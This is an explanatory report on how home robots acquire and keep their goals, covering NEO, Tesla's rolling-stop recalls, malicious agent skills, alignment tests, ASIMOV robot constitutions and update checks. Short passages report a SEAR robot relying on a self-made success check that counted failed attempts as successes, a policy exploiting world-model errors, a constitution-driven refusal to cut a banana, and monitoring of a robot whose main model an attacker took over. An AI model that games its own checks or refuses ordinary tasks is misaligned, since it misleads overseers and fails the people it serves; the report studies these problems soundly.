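It is unclear whether any customer has received 1X's home robot. The company started production at a Californian factory in April 2026, with an initial capacity of up to 10,000 robots a year. It says that customers reserved the first year's output within five days, but a reservation requires only a refundable $200 deposit. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describe a reservation as a place on a waiting list, with no promised delivery date. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000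 home humanoid robots* reports that the first robots went to internal testing, including tests in homes. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, says that employees got priority and that some American customers should receive their robots before the end of 2026. In late 2026, the Swedish business site Dagens PS found no confirmation that deliveries had begun, according to its article *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner*.

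What follows about NEO therefore rests on the company's plans, its own tests and a few demonstrations to journalists.

### How a NEO is meant to change

In the launch announcement *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) say NEO will arrive able to do basic tasks, such as opening the door to guests and fetching things, and will gain abilities with every software update. It will also remember earlier conversations and adapt its answers to them. 1X can therefore change the robot's weights after sale, and people in the household can change its memory by talking to it.

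A third route involves remote operators. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can get help from a "1X Expert", an employee in the United States who sees through the robot's cameras and controls it with a virtual-reality headset. SMARTmania explains that the owner has to schedule the session and give the expert access by voice or phone, and that lights on the robot's head change colour while the expert is connected. In an early press test, a person controlled every movement. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

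Each expert session also supplies training data for the AI model on which all NEOs run, so what an expert does in one kitchen could affect robots in others. Suppose a childless couple authorise a session in which an expert clears their worktop and puts the paring knife on a low shelf. The couple are happy with this, but another family's robot may learn from the same recording, even though that family has a toddler and didn't authorise the session. Experts' sessions therefore need the same check against safety limits as corrections made by people at home.

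Owners can refuse to share data or withdraw permission later, and 1X says the robot works without it. But its founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a social contract in which the first buyers provide data from their homes because the robot can't improve otherwise. A household that refuses keeps its own recordings out of training, but its robot would presumably still pick up other households' habits through updates trained on their data.

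Two of NEO's announced limits are easier to understand than anything it learns, because neither depends on the robot's judgement about what someone wants. The owner can mark rooms that the robot must not enter, and 1X blocks cooking at launch. But a no-go area covers a whole room, so a robot that must stay out of the bathroom can't clean it either. An owner also can't use a no-go area to set a rule like "no blades on the low shelf", which depends on the object as well as the place. 1X can presumably lift the block on cooking in an update, so an owner who bought a robot that couldn't use the stove might then have one that can, without having asked for it.

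1X also promises to blur people in the images that experts see, though SMARTmania points out that this leaves letters on the table readable. It also recalls that development versions of the Roomba robot vacuum took photographs in testers' homes in 2020. Contract workers who labelled the images shared some, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and the companies involved said the sharing broke their contracts. The leak was a privacy failure rather than a failure of the robot's goals, but it shows why owners shouldn't assume that a promise about recordings is technically enforced.

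### The model that is supposed to let NEO teach itself

In January 2026, 1X issued a press release with the headline claim that NEO was starting to learn on its own. The new software, the 1X World Model, works in three steps:

1. It takes a written request and an image from the robot's camera, and generates a short video of NEO doing the task.
2. A second network works out which movements would take the robot from one frame of the video to the next.
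3. The robot carries out those movements.

1X (2026) built the video generator from a model trained on internet video, then trained it further on 900 hours of first-person video from people and 70 hours of robot data. In tests with 30 attempts per task, the robot had some success with six tasks, including ironing a shirt and using a watering can, but failed every attempt to draw a smiley face or pour cereal.

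This design helps people check a robot's goals, because its plan for the next few seconds is a video they can watch. When 1X asked for "pull tissue", the model sometimes generated a video of NEO picking up the whole box. The robot almost never succeeded when it executed bad videos like this. 1X then generated eight videos at a time and executed the best one, which raised the success rate from 30% to 45%. If each rate came from 20 attempts, the gain is three successes and could be luck. A person can choose the best video, and 1X suggests that a vision-language model could do it instead.

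Whoever selects the video also influences the goal, much as the judge of a robot's attempts does in RECAP. A maker could have the selector reject any video in which a blade ends up within a child's reach. There should be time for this check, since the system currently needs about 12 seconds of computing for every 5 seconds of movement. The check would still miss some dangers because, as 1X acknowledges, a video can look right while the real robot reaches too far or not far enough.

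Small changes in training also affected how the robot interpreted an instruction. Versions trained without the first-person film, or without detailed descriptions of the training videos, misinterpreted "scrub dish" and never succeeded at it. The version trained with both succeeded at least some of the time. If an owner received one of these versions as an update, the same words would produce different behaviour.

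None of these results involves a robot teaching itself. *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model to help bots learn* reports that a spokesperson said 1X wasn't claiming today's robots could do a new task straight after being shown a video and given a prompt. In its own technical account, 1X describes self-teaching as an aim, with robots trying things, evaluating the results and improving from them. If robots do learn this way, whoever designs the evaluation will also influence their goals.

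### Cars that rolled through stop signs

Tesla's driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, offered three driving profiles named Chill, Average and Assertive. In its description of Assertive, Tesla told drivers that the car might perform rolling stops, passing a stop sign slowly without halting. Tesla thus presented how closely the car followed the law as a matter of personal style.

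In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their software could take them through junctions with stop signs on every side without stopping, at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to the recall report Tesla filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the software did this only if the function was switched on, visibility was good enough, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries. After meetings with the regulator, it disabled the function through an over-the-air update, so owners didn't have to take their cars to a garage.

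The cars in this case had goal integrity as defined at the start. They kept to their maker's limits, did what their drivers had selected, and got the function through an authorised update. No learned mistake or intruder was involved. But the maker's limits were too loose, and an outside body had to get them changed. A home robot could likewise pass every check on whether it follows its maker's intentions and still be unsafe because of those intentions.

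The conditions for a rolling stop also resemble rules that a robot maker might be tempted to use. For example, a "quick tidy" setting might let the robot leave knives on the low shelf if it detects no child in the flat. Like the car's rule, this is safe only if the robot detects everyone who could be hurt, and it might miss a child asleep in the next room. The flat also has to stay free of children for as long as the knives are on the shelf, whereas a car leaves the junction within seconds.

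A second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 Teslas with the same software. The regulator was concerned that the cars could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, enter junctions on a yellow light without enough caution, respond poorly to changes in speed limits, or pass a stop sign without stopping completely. The first recall was meant to end that last behaviour. Switching off the function evidently hadn't ensured that every car would stop, so a maker that deletes a bad setting still has to test what the machine does afterwards. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but issued another software update. In October 2025 the regulator opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or driven into the wrong lane.

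Cars also show how much a single update can do. If a maker with 10,000 robots sends out a tidying skill that treats tablets as clutter, every household may have the fault by the next morning. Once someone notices the fault, the maker can remove it just as quickly.

### Skills from a store

Owners may also add behaviour that the maker didn't write. In December 2025, Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, opened an app store where users can download movements such as dances for its humanoids. A robot replaying a dance has little chance to pursue a wrong goal, though it could still hit someone. A tidying skill would be riskier, because the robot has to decide what counts as tidy. I know of no public count of harmful skills in a robot app store, or of any independent account of how well a store's checks work.

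Registries of skills for software agents give some idea of the scale of the problem, though their figures don't cover robots. Skills are packages of instructions and code that extend assistants such as OpenClaw. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, scanned 150,108 skills from seven public registries. Their scanner flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed 400 of these as malicious after reviewing them by hand. They had reported all 400 but were still waiting for the registries to confirm them. They cite an earlier scan by another team that confirmed 157 malicious skills out of 98,380.

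The larger scan found about one malicious skill in every 375. Someone who installed ten at random would have a 2.6% chance of getting at least one, although real users choose popular skills, which may be safer or may be the ones attackers imitate. The true share of malicious skills is probably higher, because the researchers reviewed only flagged skills and the scanner can miss some. The scanner's results on a test set of 200 skills can't be used to estimate how many it missed, because the test set evidently differed from the registries. It wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills in the test set, which would mean about 7,500 false alarms among the 150,000 skills scanned, but it flagged only 620 of those in total.

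ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, already checked submissions with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and with its own scanner. Wang and colleagues report that such tools either miss many malicious skills or raise too many false alarms.

These scanners look for skills that steal data or take control of an agent. The tidying skill imagined earlier, which puts everything on the nearest free surface, does neither, so it would pass. To find its fault, a robot store would also have to run the skill on a robot, or in a good simulation, and test whether it leaves knives or medicines within children's reach.

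### When the maker withdraws

A home robot can still depend on its maker after the owner has paid for it. Moxie, a talking companion robot for children, sold for about $800. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. Moxie's conversation ran on the company's servers, so the robot would lose its main function when they went offline, even if its hardware still worked. Some parents had to explain this to children who regarded the robot as a friend.

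Embodied then released an update that let owners connect Moxie to a server they ran themselves, so people with the technical skill to do this could keep using the robot. The update also gave control of the robot's goals to whoever runs the server, since that person now decides what instructions Moxie's language model receives. A parent might welcome that control, but Embodied's limits on conversations with children would last only if the person running the server kept them.

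Some newer robots depend on their makers in similar ways. Realbotix plans to deliver the first 250 companion robots of a new series in the second half of 2027, and the robots require a monthly subscription to its configuration app to operate. NEO has a powerful computer on board, but in the tests described above the World Model ran on a separate server. If 1X ran it that way in homes and then shut the server down, the robots would lose any skills that depended on it.

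A sale of the company could matter as much as a closure. 1X's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to sell or transfer customers' information in a merger or bankruptcy. A buyer that also acquired the ability to issue updates could change what the robots do, and might want them to serve different purposes.

### Faults that never reach a record

Suppose that 50 employees each take a robot home for 100 evenings and none finds a knife on the low shelf. After no faults in $n$ independent trials, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Here $n$ is 5,000, so the rate could be as high as 0.06% per evening, or six knives on low shelves every night across 10,000 homes. The calculation also assumes that employees' homes resemble everyone else's, but robotics engineers may have fewer toddlers or be more patient than other owners.

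The maker would hear about only some of these knives. If owners notice one in five and report one in ten of those, six a night would lead to about 44 reports a year. An outsider who knew of these reports still couldn't work out the rate without knowing how many robots were in use and how often they tidied up. Zhou's estimate matters because, if most humanoids are standing idle, dividing faults by robots sold makes them look much safer than they are.

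Reports will also miss faults that owners don't recognise as faults. An owner may notice a broken glass, but she is less likely to report that the robot has gradually started asking her fewer questions, or that it now does what her ten-year-old says. Even the Tesla records have this gap, since the recall report gives the number of cars with the rolling-stop function but not how many stop signs they rolled through.

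A maker could fill part of the gap by publishing how many hours its robots work, which software version each one runs, and how often people undo the robots' work. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of a home fleet's goals. To do one, auditors would sample robots that have spent months with families and check how each one now behaves, for example where it puts the knives.

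## Tests of whether a robot has the intended goals

An auditor could watch a robot for weeks without seeing the one situation in which it goes wrong. Brown and colleagues studied a quicker method, which they compare to a driving test. A tester asks the robot a few well-chosen questions and decides from its answers whether it has the intended goal. The result is certain under strong assumptions, but today's home robots meet few of them, so their makers have to rely mostly on weaker tests.

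### A few questions instead of weeks of watching

The method starts from a person's reward function $R$. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the highest total reward that any policy could expect from situation $s$ onwards, and $V^{\pi'}_R(s)$ the total that the robot's own policy $\pi'$ can expect. The person's reward function scores both. The robot is $\epsilon$-aligned if

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every situation } s.$$

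Because this must hold in every situation, a robot can't make up for one terrible evening with many good ones. If $\epsilon$ is 0, the robot always acts as well as possible by the person's standards.

Brown and colleagues then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi$ lists facts about the situation and $w$ gives each fact a weight. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the total of each feature that the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as intended afterwards. The intended policy prefers $a$ to $b$ exactly when

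$$w^\top\big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0.$$

With two features, each possible pair of weights is a point on a plane. Each choice between two actions gives a line through the origin, and only the points on one side of it, called a half-space, lead to the intended choice. Weights in all the half-spaces make the intended policy optimal. Many lines are redundant because others already exclude the same points, so the tester needs only one question for each remaining line.

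Suppose a kitchen robot carries up to four objects on a tray, each a mug or a knife, and puts the whole load either on the low shelf or in a high cupboard. The first feature counts the objects on the low shelf, where the owner can reach them easily. The second counts the knives there, where a child can reach them too. The owner's weights are 1 and −10, and the cupboard scores 0. She therefore wants a load of only mugs on the low shelf and any load with a knife in the cupboard, since even three mugs and one knife would score 4 − 10 = −6 on the shelf.

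There are 14 possible loads, but two questions are enough to test them all. If the robot would put a single mug on the low shelf, then $w_1 > 0$. If it would put three mugs and a knife in the cupboard, then $4w_1 + w_2 < 0$. Any weights that pass both tests also give the right answer for the other 12 loads, because removing a mug or swapping one for a knife only makes the shelf less attractive.

A robot with weights 1 and −3.5 would get 13 of the 14 loads right, including a knife on its own. Its only mistake would be to put three mugs and a knife on the low shelf, because 4 − 3.5 is above zero. An observer might wait months to see that load, but asking the second question would reveal the fault at once.

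This mistake lowers the owner's reward by 6. Counting one load at a time, the robot is therefore aligned if the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 6 but not if it is 5. With $\epsilon$ at 5, a robot that put all four mugs in the wrong place would still count as aligned, because that lowers the reward by only 4. Choosing $\epsilon$ requires a judgement about which mistakes are serious, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

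The inequalities have to be strict. If the test allowed zero, a robot with both weights at zero would pass, even though it has no preference about where knives go.

### Ways of asking

A tester may not be able to ask a robot for its weights, but Brown and colleagues prove that other kinds of question also work. In the table, $k$ is the number of features and $d$ is the largest number of situations that a single action can lead to.

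| What the tester asks about | Kitchen example | Questions needed for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | "What are your two weights?" | 1 |
| Rewards | "What is a knife on the low shelf worth?" | At most $k$ |
| Values | "How much reward do you expect from here, and after each action?" | At most $k(d+1)$ |
| Preferences | "Would you rather put this load on the shelf or in the cupboard?" | 2 in this example |
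| Actions | Hand over the tray and watch | No finite number is enough |

Watching a robot's actions can't make us certain that it has the intended goals, because a robot that acts partly at random may do the right thing every time someone checks. For example, a robot that puts the knife away correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row.

A tester who can only watch a robot's actions must choose which situations to stage. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them, using software agents in small grid worlds. All three are designed never to fail an agent that acts optimally, but they can pass a bad one. The first chose the situations that would best teach the goal to a learner, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. The second chose the situations behind the non-redundant lines, which took fewer questions but let more bad agents pass. The third chose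 situations where the best action was much better than the average one. It needed more questions as the grid grew, even though the goal was no more complicated. Tests that asked for weights or preferences made no errors.

A tester who can build any world she likes needs only two test worlds to check a rational robot's goal across every environment with the same situations and rewards. In each world, the robot can stay where it is or gamble between the best situation and the worst. Suppose the tester values a situation at 0.7, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and allows an error of 0.05. The robot should refuse a 65% chance of the best situation and accept a 75% chance. If it does, its value for that situation must lie between 0.65 and 0.75. However, the tester has to see the robot's choice in every situation, and nobody can build a real kitchen where the robot gambles between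 a tidy room and an injured child.

In practice, an owner can't write down her reward function either. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues therefore estimated a simulated person's reward function from her choices between pairs of routes, then turned the most useful choices into a test. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them used six questions out of 100. When the researchers supplied real preferences themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%, on a set in which roughly half the reward functions were aligned. They judged whether each reward function really was aligned by looking at a single route, and they call this procedure unjustified because a bad goal may affect behaviour only in situations that the route never reaches.

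### Why a VLA can't take this test

The proofs assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the best action according to some reward function. They also assume that the tester knows the features, that the robot shares them, and that answers are truthful. A VLA meets few of these conditions.

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn by copying demonstrations, so they have no reward weights to report. The test is short because a rational robot's answer about one load limits how it can answer about the others. A VLA that reaches for where the milk used to be doesn't generalise this consistently.

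The features are also a problem, because a network may have no internal distinction that matches "knife within a child's reach". Brown and colleagues note that features can be complicated and that a neural network can learn them, but the tester still has to know what they are.

A VLA outputs only movements, so a tester can question it only by giving it tasks and watching how it moves, which never gives certainty. Some VLAs also start each movement from random noise, as Li and colleagues explain in their survey of VLA safety, so the same request in the same kitchen can lead to different movements. A planner built on a language model can answer questions about trays in words, but its answers don't guarantee what the arm will do.

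The method is still useful for other parts of the robot. A maker could have the success model, which judges whether a task went well, score a picture of three mugs and a knife on the low shelf. The maker could also use the arithmetic to choose which loads to give the real robot.

### Staging the situation

In a behavioural test, the tester sets up a situation, gives an instruction and records what the robot does. Because of the instruction shortcuts described earlier, testers have to vary the request and the scene separately. To cover goal integrity as a whole, they should also have a guest make some of the requests and include evenings when the robot should ask or do nothing.

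*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends scoring a robot by comparing the final state with what the user intended instead of with the literal instruction. A robot that obeys "put everything on the low shelf" would then lose points for putting a knife there. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) describes several tests that measure more than whether the robot finished its task. SafeManip checks for forbidden states and for steps in the wrong order, such as moving a pan before turning off the hob. NIABench scores whether and when a robot helps, and includes cases where it should leave things alone.

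In RoboArena, several laboratories compare pairs of policies on real robots, so the results depend less on any one laboratory's set-up. Such comparisons can show which of two policies is better but not whether either is safe, since both might leave knives within reach.

Another approach is to give the robot an instruction it should refuse. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six language models controlling robot arms, using four unsafe instructions. In most trials, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object. The researchers set up the test and ran the first model in under two days, and each further model took three to eight hours, so the time required is not a good reason to skip such tests.

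A robot that refuses every harmful request can still be dangerous during ordinary chores. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a set of safety tests for robots controlled by AI models. In its examples, Claude Opus 5.5 drops a phone into water and GPT-6 Astra carries a cup of milk over a power strip. A test of refusals would presumably miss the error with the milk, because asking for milk is harmless.

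None of these tests covers months of living with a family. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, no benchmark yet measures whether real robots fulfil real users' intentions from start to finish across several sessions.

### ASIMOV and robot constitutions

Researchers at Google DeepMind ask models about imagined accidents involving children, because staging real ones would be unacceptable. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation.

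They produced the picture questions in four steps:

1. They took ordinary images of homes and offices from videos that robots and people had recorded during everyday tasks.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that reads images and text, suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
3. An image generator made the change.
4. Gemini wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones.

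Context matters because the same act can be fine in one job and terrible in another. A demolition robot may pick up a chainsaw to cut a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table shouldn't.

Other questions came from American hospitals' injury reports. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget the guard. The researchers made some of these questions harder by having a model add a fact that reversed the right answer. People labelled 1,140 of the instructions in the evaluation set. A model's alignment rate is the percentage of its answers that match labels like these.

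A robot constitution is a list of rules in plain language that the model reads before each question. The researchers built constitutions from the rules written in step 4. The most successful method went through a long list of rules and added one only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it didn't conflict with the rules already there.

A model then amended the rules automatically. It invented a situation in which a rule would give a bad result, rewrote the rule to handle it, and repeated this until it found no more such situations. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which could stop it performing life-saving surgery. The amended law required the robot to minimise harm instead.

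The researchers tested 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In an adversarial version of the test, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. The table gives alignment rates in per cent for a few of the constitutions.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
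| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| Two-line "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 generated rules, amended ten times | 85.7 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is an average of the two versions. Without a constitution the average is 58.6%, but most of that gap comes from the adversarial version. In normal use, the constitution with the best average score raised alignment only from 83.6% to 87.7%, and the two-line rule did slightly better. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the question put to the model was vaguer without a constitution (whether an instruction was undesirable) than with one (whether it broke the rules). The top score is the best of 339 on one set of questions, so part of its lead is probably luck.

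Long, specific rules seem to help most when something has corrupted the model's own judgement. Amending improved the generated rules but made the Three Laws worse. The best constitution is about 298,000 characters long, too long for most owners to read, but a version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%.

Rules can also make a robot too cautious. In a live demonstration, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. In another, it objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. A kitchen robot that reasoned this way would be useless for preparing fruit.

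### From judging a scene to acting in it

A model that recognises danger in a description may still choose a dangerous action. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, measured part of this gap with ASIMOV-2.0, a revised benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written situations on average. The best score was about 74% when they had to say how a proposed action would change the risk, and about 66% when they had to say how severe the likely injury would be after the action.

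A model might identify knives as dangerous for toddlers but fail to infer that moving a stool to the counter puts the knife block within a toddler's reach.

The models were worse at recognising risks in video than in text. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower on video and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only modestly. Another test gave each model one of the robot's physical limits, such as the most it could lift, and asked it to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on 200 more examples, a Google robotics model had a lower violation rate than any of the others, so some of this weakness may be easy to repair.

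These figures are for models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But no robot moved even in the video and picture tests, so a model that pointed to the right mug was not tested on picking it up.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to how a robot works. Google DeepMind introduced it in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans tasks and leaves the movements to a VLA. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the benchmark tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is unsure. A planner that passes might refuse to send an arm holding a knife to the low shelf. But the arm could still go there by mistake after the planner had sent it to the block.

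*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model beat its predecessor and other leading models on two other safety benchmarks, one for obeying physical limits and one for detecting people nearby. It also reports that the model stopped a humanoid when someone came close and let it resume once the area was clear. These are Google DeepMind's own results, and the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

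### What a clean record proves

For a robot that a tester can only watch, the number of trials limits what she can conclude. The $3/n$ rule, applied earlier to employees' homes, comes from a short calculation. If the robot fails in a fraction $p$ of independent trials, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

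The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. For a robot that does 20 tasks a day, or 7,300 a year, that would mean 73 failures a year. The 1% is an upper bound, and the actual rate may be lower. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

To rule out more than one failure a year in a home, the maker would need about 21,900 trials without a failure. At five minutes per trial, this would take one robot 76 days, running nonstop.

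A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable. Sermanet and colleagues also tested a second model as a check on a self-driving robot whose main model an attacker had taken over. With several of the constitutions, the second model caught all seven dangerous commands. The approximation $3/n$ is poor for so few trials, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 35% on the share of dangerous commands it might miss.

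The trials also have to include enough dangerous objects. If 1 in 20 of the objects in the 300 trials is a knife or a box of tablets, only 15 trials test the safety limit, and the upper bound for those objects is 18%. Testers should therefore run and report trials with dangerous objects separately.

Trials in the same kitchen may not be independent. Suppose testers run 30 trials in each of ten kitchens, but whether the robot fails depends entirely on the layout. The other 29 trials in each kitchen then add no information, and if the robot passes every trial, the upper bound on the share of kitchens in which it fails is still 26%.

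### Simulators and learned world models

A simulator can run 21,900 trials overnight without putting a child at risk. Some researchers build digital twins, which are virtual copies of real scenes, and vary the objects and layout. It is hard to know whether the real robot would behave as the simulated one does.

A simulator may correctly show which of two robots will do better in a real kitchen and still get their failure rates wrong. For a safety limit, the maker needs both the ranking and the failure rates. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 coordinated tasks better than its predecessor in simulation, with a real robot and with a person controlling the robot remotely. The simulator therefore ranked the two models correctly, but a random guess would have had a 50% chance of doing the same.

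One way to estimate it is to run some of the simulated tasks on the real robot too and correct for the difference:

$$\text{estimated real rate} = \text{rate in all simulated trials} + (\text{real rate} - \text{simulated rate in the paired trials}).$$

Suppose the robot misplaces the knife in 20 of 10,000 simulated trials, or 0.2%. The maker repeats 200 of these trials with a real robot. The simulated robot got all 200 right, but the real one misplaces the knife in four, or 2%. Adding this difference to the simulated rate gives an estimated real-world rate of 2.2%.

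Even if all 200 pairs had agreed, by the rule for clean records the real robot could still go wrong where the simulated one doesn't in up to 3/200, or 1.5%, of trials. Running a million more simulated trials wouldn't reduce that figure. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* mentions RoboDojo, which connects simulation with standardised experiments on remote robots and could make such paired trials cheaper. No published study appears to have measured how well simulated and real household robots agree about safety limits such as where knives go.

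A learned world model is a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. To test a policy with one, researchers give the policy a starting image, feed its chosen movement to the world model, return the predicted image to the policy and repeat. This avoids building a virtual kitchen by hand, but errors in the predictions can make the robot's behaviour look better than it is. If the training videos almost always show knives going into the block, the model may show the knife going there even when the movements would take it to the shelf.

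Generated video can also break the laws of physics, which is why Jindal and colleagues discarded some of their clips for ASIMOV-2.0. A maker can check a world model by feeding it the movements from real recordings, including recordings of mistakes, and comparing its predicted endings with the real ones.

A person or an automated system then has to judge thousands of videos. Gemini Robotics ER 2 placed a robot's progress in the correct one of five bands 57.4% of the time, which Hansen and Xu report was better than competing models. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs. If 1% of 10,000 runs are failures, it flags 585 runs, of which 495 are false alarms. A person would have to review all 585 to find the 90 real failures among them.

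### Looking inside the network

If testers could read a robot's goal from the activity of its neural network, they could find a wrong goal before the robot made a mistake. A common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from that activity, such as whether the arm is heading for the shelf or the block. If the probe also works on new recordings, the activity contains that information.

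However, the network may not use the information a probe finds. In the experiments on moved objects, π0.5's attention followed the milk carton to its new position while the arm went to the old one. A probe could have located the milk correctly and wrongly reassured the tester. To check whether the network uses the information, the tester has to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. When Chen and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, they redirected the arm in only about half of the runs, so the state was far from a complete description of what the robot would do.

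Such a test can also detect only goals that someone has thought to look for. A probe for "shelf or block" won't reveal that the robot now treats tablets as clutter.

A model's written reasoning is an easier but less direct source of evidence. Jindal and colleagues give an example in which a robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the model is asked to point to items that meet this constraint. In its reasoning, the model restated the request as finding objects that violate the constraint, and it then pointed to a smoking rope. The reasoning showed that the model had noticed the heat but misread the task, which the answer alone would not have revealed.

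A maker could search a robot's written reasoning for similar mistakes, but that reasoning may leave out what determined the action. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that outputs only movements writes no reasoning to search. No published study appears to have predicted a real household robot's goal from its internal activity and checked the prediction over weeks of use.

### What a signature proves

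A maker can sign its software so that robots reject altered copies. The maker computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. The robot checks the signature with the matching public key and checks that the hash matches the file it received. If both checks succeed, someone with the maker's secret key signed exactly this file.

Signing updates helps keep changes to authorised channels by protecting the robot from a stranger who tampers with an update, but it doesn't verify what the software does. If the maker trains a robot with a success model that doesn't account for knives, the signature on the resulting weights will still be valid. An update package can also have a valid signature if an employee left the rule about blades out of the planner's instructions.

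The signature covers only the files in the package, not the notes that the robot writes about its owner. If the planner runs on another company's server, that company can change the planner while every file on the robot still passes the check.

Signatures are more useful when the maker combines them with tests. Testers can include the software's fingerprint in a signed report of their trials, along with the number of trials with knives and the kitchens they used. An owner or auditor can then check that the robot in the house runs the version that was tested, but the report is still of little use if the trials were poor.

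## Checks on each update and during operation

A signed test report covers one version of the software on one robot body, under the conditions the testers chose. Within a month of delivery, the owner may dictate a new rule, a technician may replace the gripper, and the maker may send new weights. After each change, the maker has to work out which old test results still apply. It also needs safeguards that work while the robot is moving, because some faults will get past any test.

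### How old results stop applying

Luo and colleagues warn in their October 2026 survey of self-improving robots that a safety guard holds only for the controller, action scaling and reset routine it was validated with. The scaling is easy to overlook. A policy network often outputs numbers in a fixed range, and other software converts them into movements using statistics from the training data. FAN, a method in the survey, shows that updating those statistics changes which movement a given number produces.

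Suppose the maker limits the arm's speed near people to 20 centimetres per second by capping the network's output at 0.5, where 1 means 40 centimetres per second. If the next model learns from faster demonstrations and 1 comes to mean 80 centimetres per second, the unchanged cap allows the arm to move at 40. The maker can prevent this by keeping the old scaling, as FAN does, or by enforcing the limit in centimetres per second after converting the output to a speed.

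Further training can also make a robot worse while its scores improve. PlayWorld trained a robot policy inside a learned world model. With prolonged training, the policy's reward in the world model could keep rising while its success on the real robot fell, because it had adapted to small errors in the model's predictions. A maker that tested each version only in that world model would have approved the worse ones, whereas new trials on a real robot would have revealed the decline.

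A robot's own success check can also mislead it. In one run of SEAR, a simulated study of robots that explore by themselves, the robot saved a program for verifying success and kept using it. Of the 699 later attempts that the program counted as successes, 91% had failed. The run's final success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two sibling runs without the program.

### An update gate

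An update gate is a set of checks that a changed model, memory or skill must pass before the robot uses it. A simple statistical gate compares the candidate $L'$ with the current version $L$. If $J$ is the average score on a set of tasks, the gate accepts the candidate only when

$$\text{lower confidence bound on } \big(J(L') - J(L)\big) > 0.$$

For example, if the old version succeeds in 180 of 200 trials and the new one in 186, the difference is 3 percentage points. Its 95% lower bound is about −1.6 points, so the gate rejects the update. With 2,000 trials of each version and the same success rates, the lower bound is above zero and the update passes.

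Luo and colleagues describe two simulation studies in which it helped to adopt only updates that passed a check. In the first, an AI agent repeatedly revised the software around a robot's policy. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds, but keeping only those that beat the current version raised success on new tasks from 51% to 67%. In the second, Robo-COP adopted a retrained policy only after verifying that it was an improvement, and reached 73.8%, compared with 65.8% for retraining on a fixed schedule.

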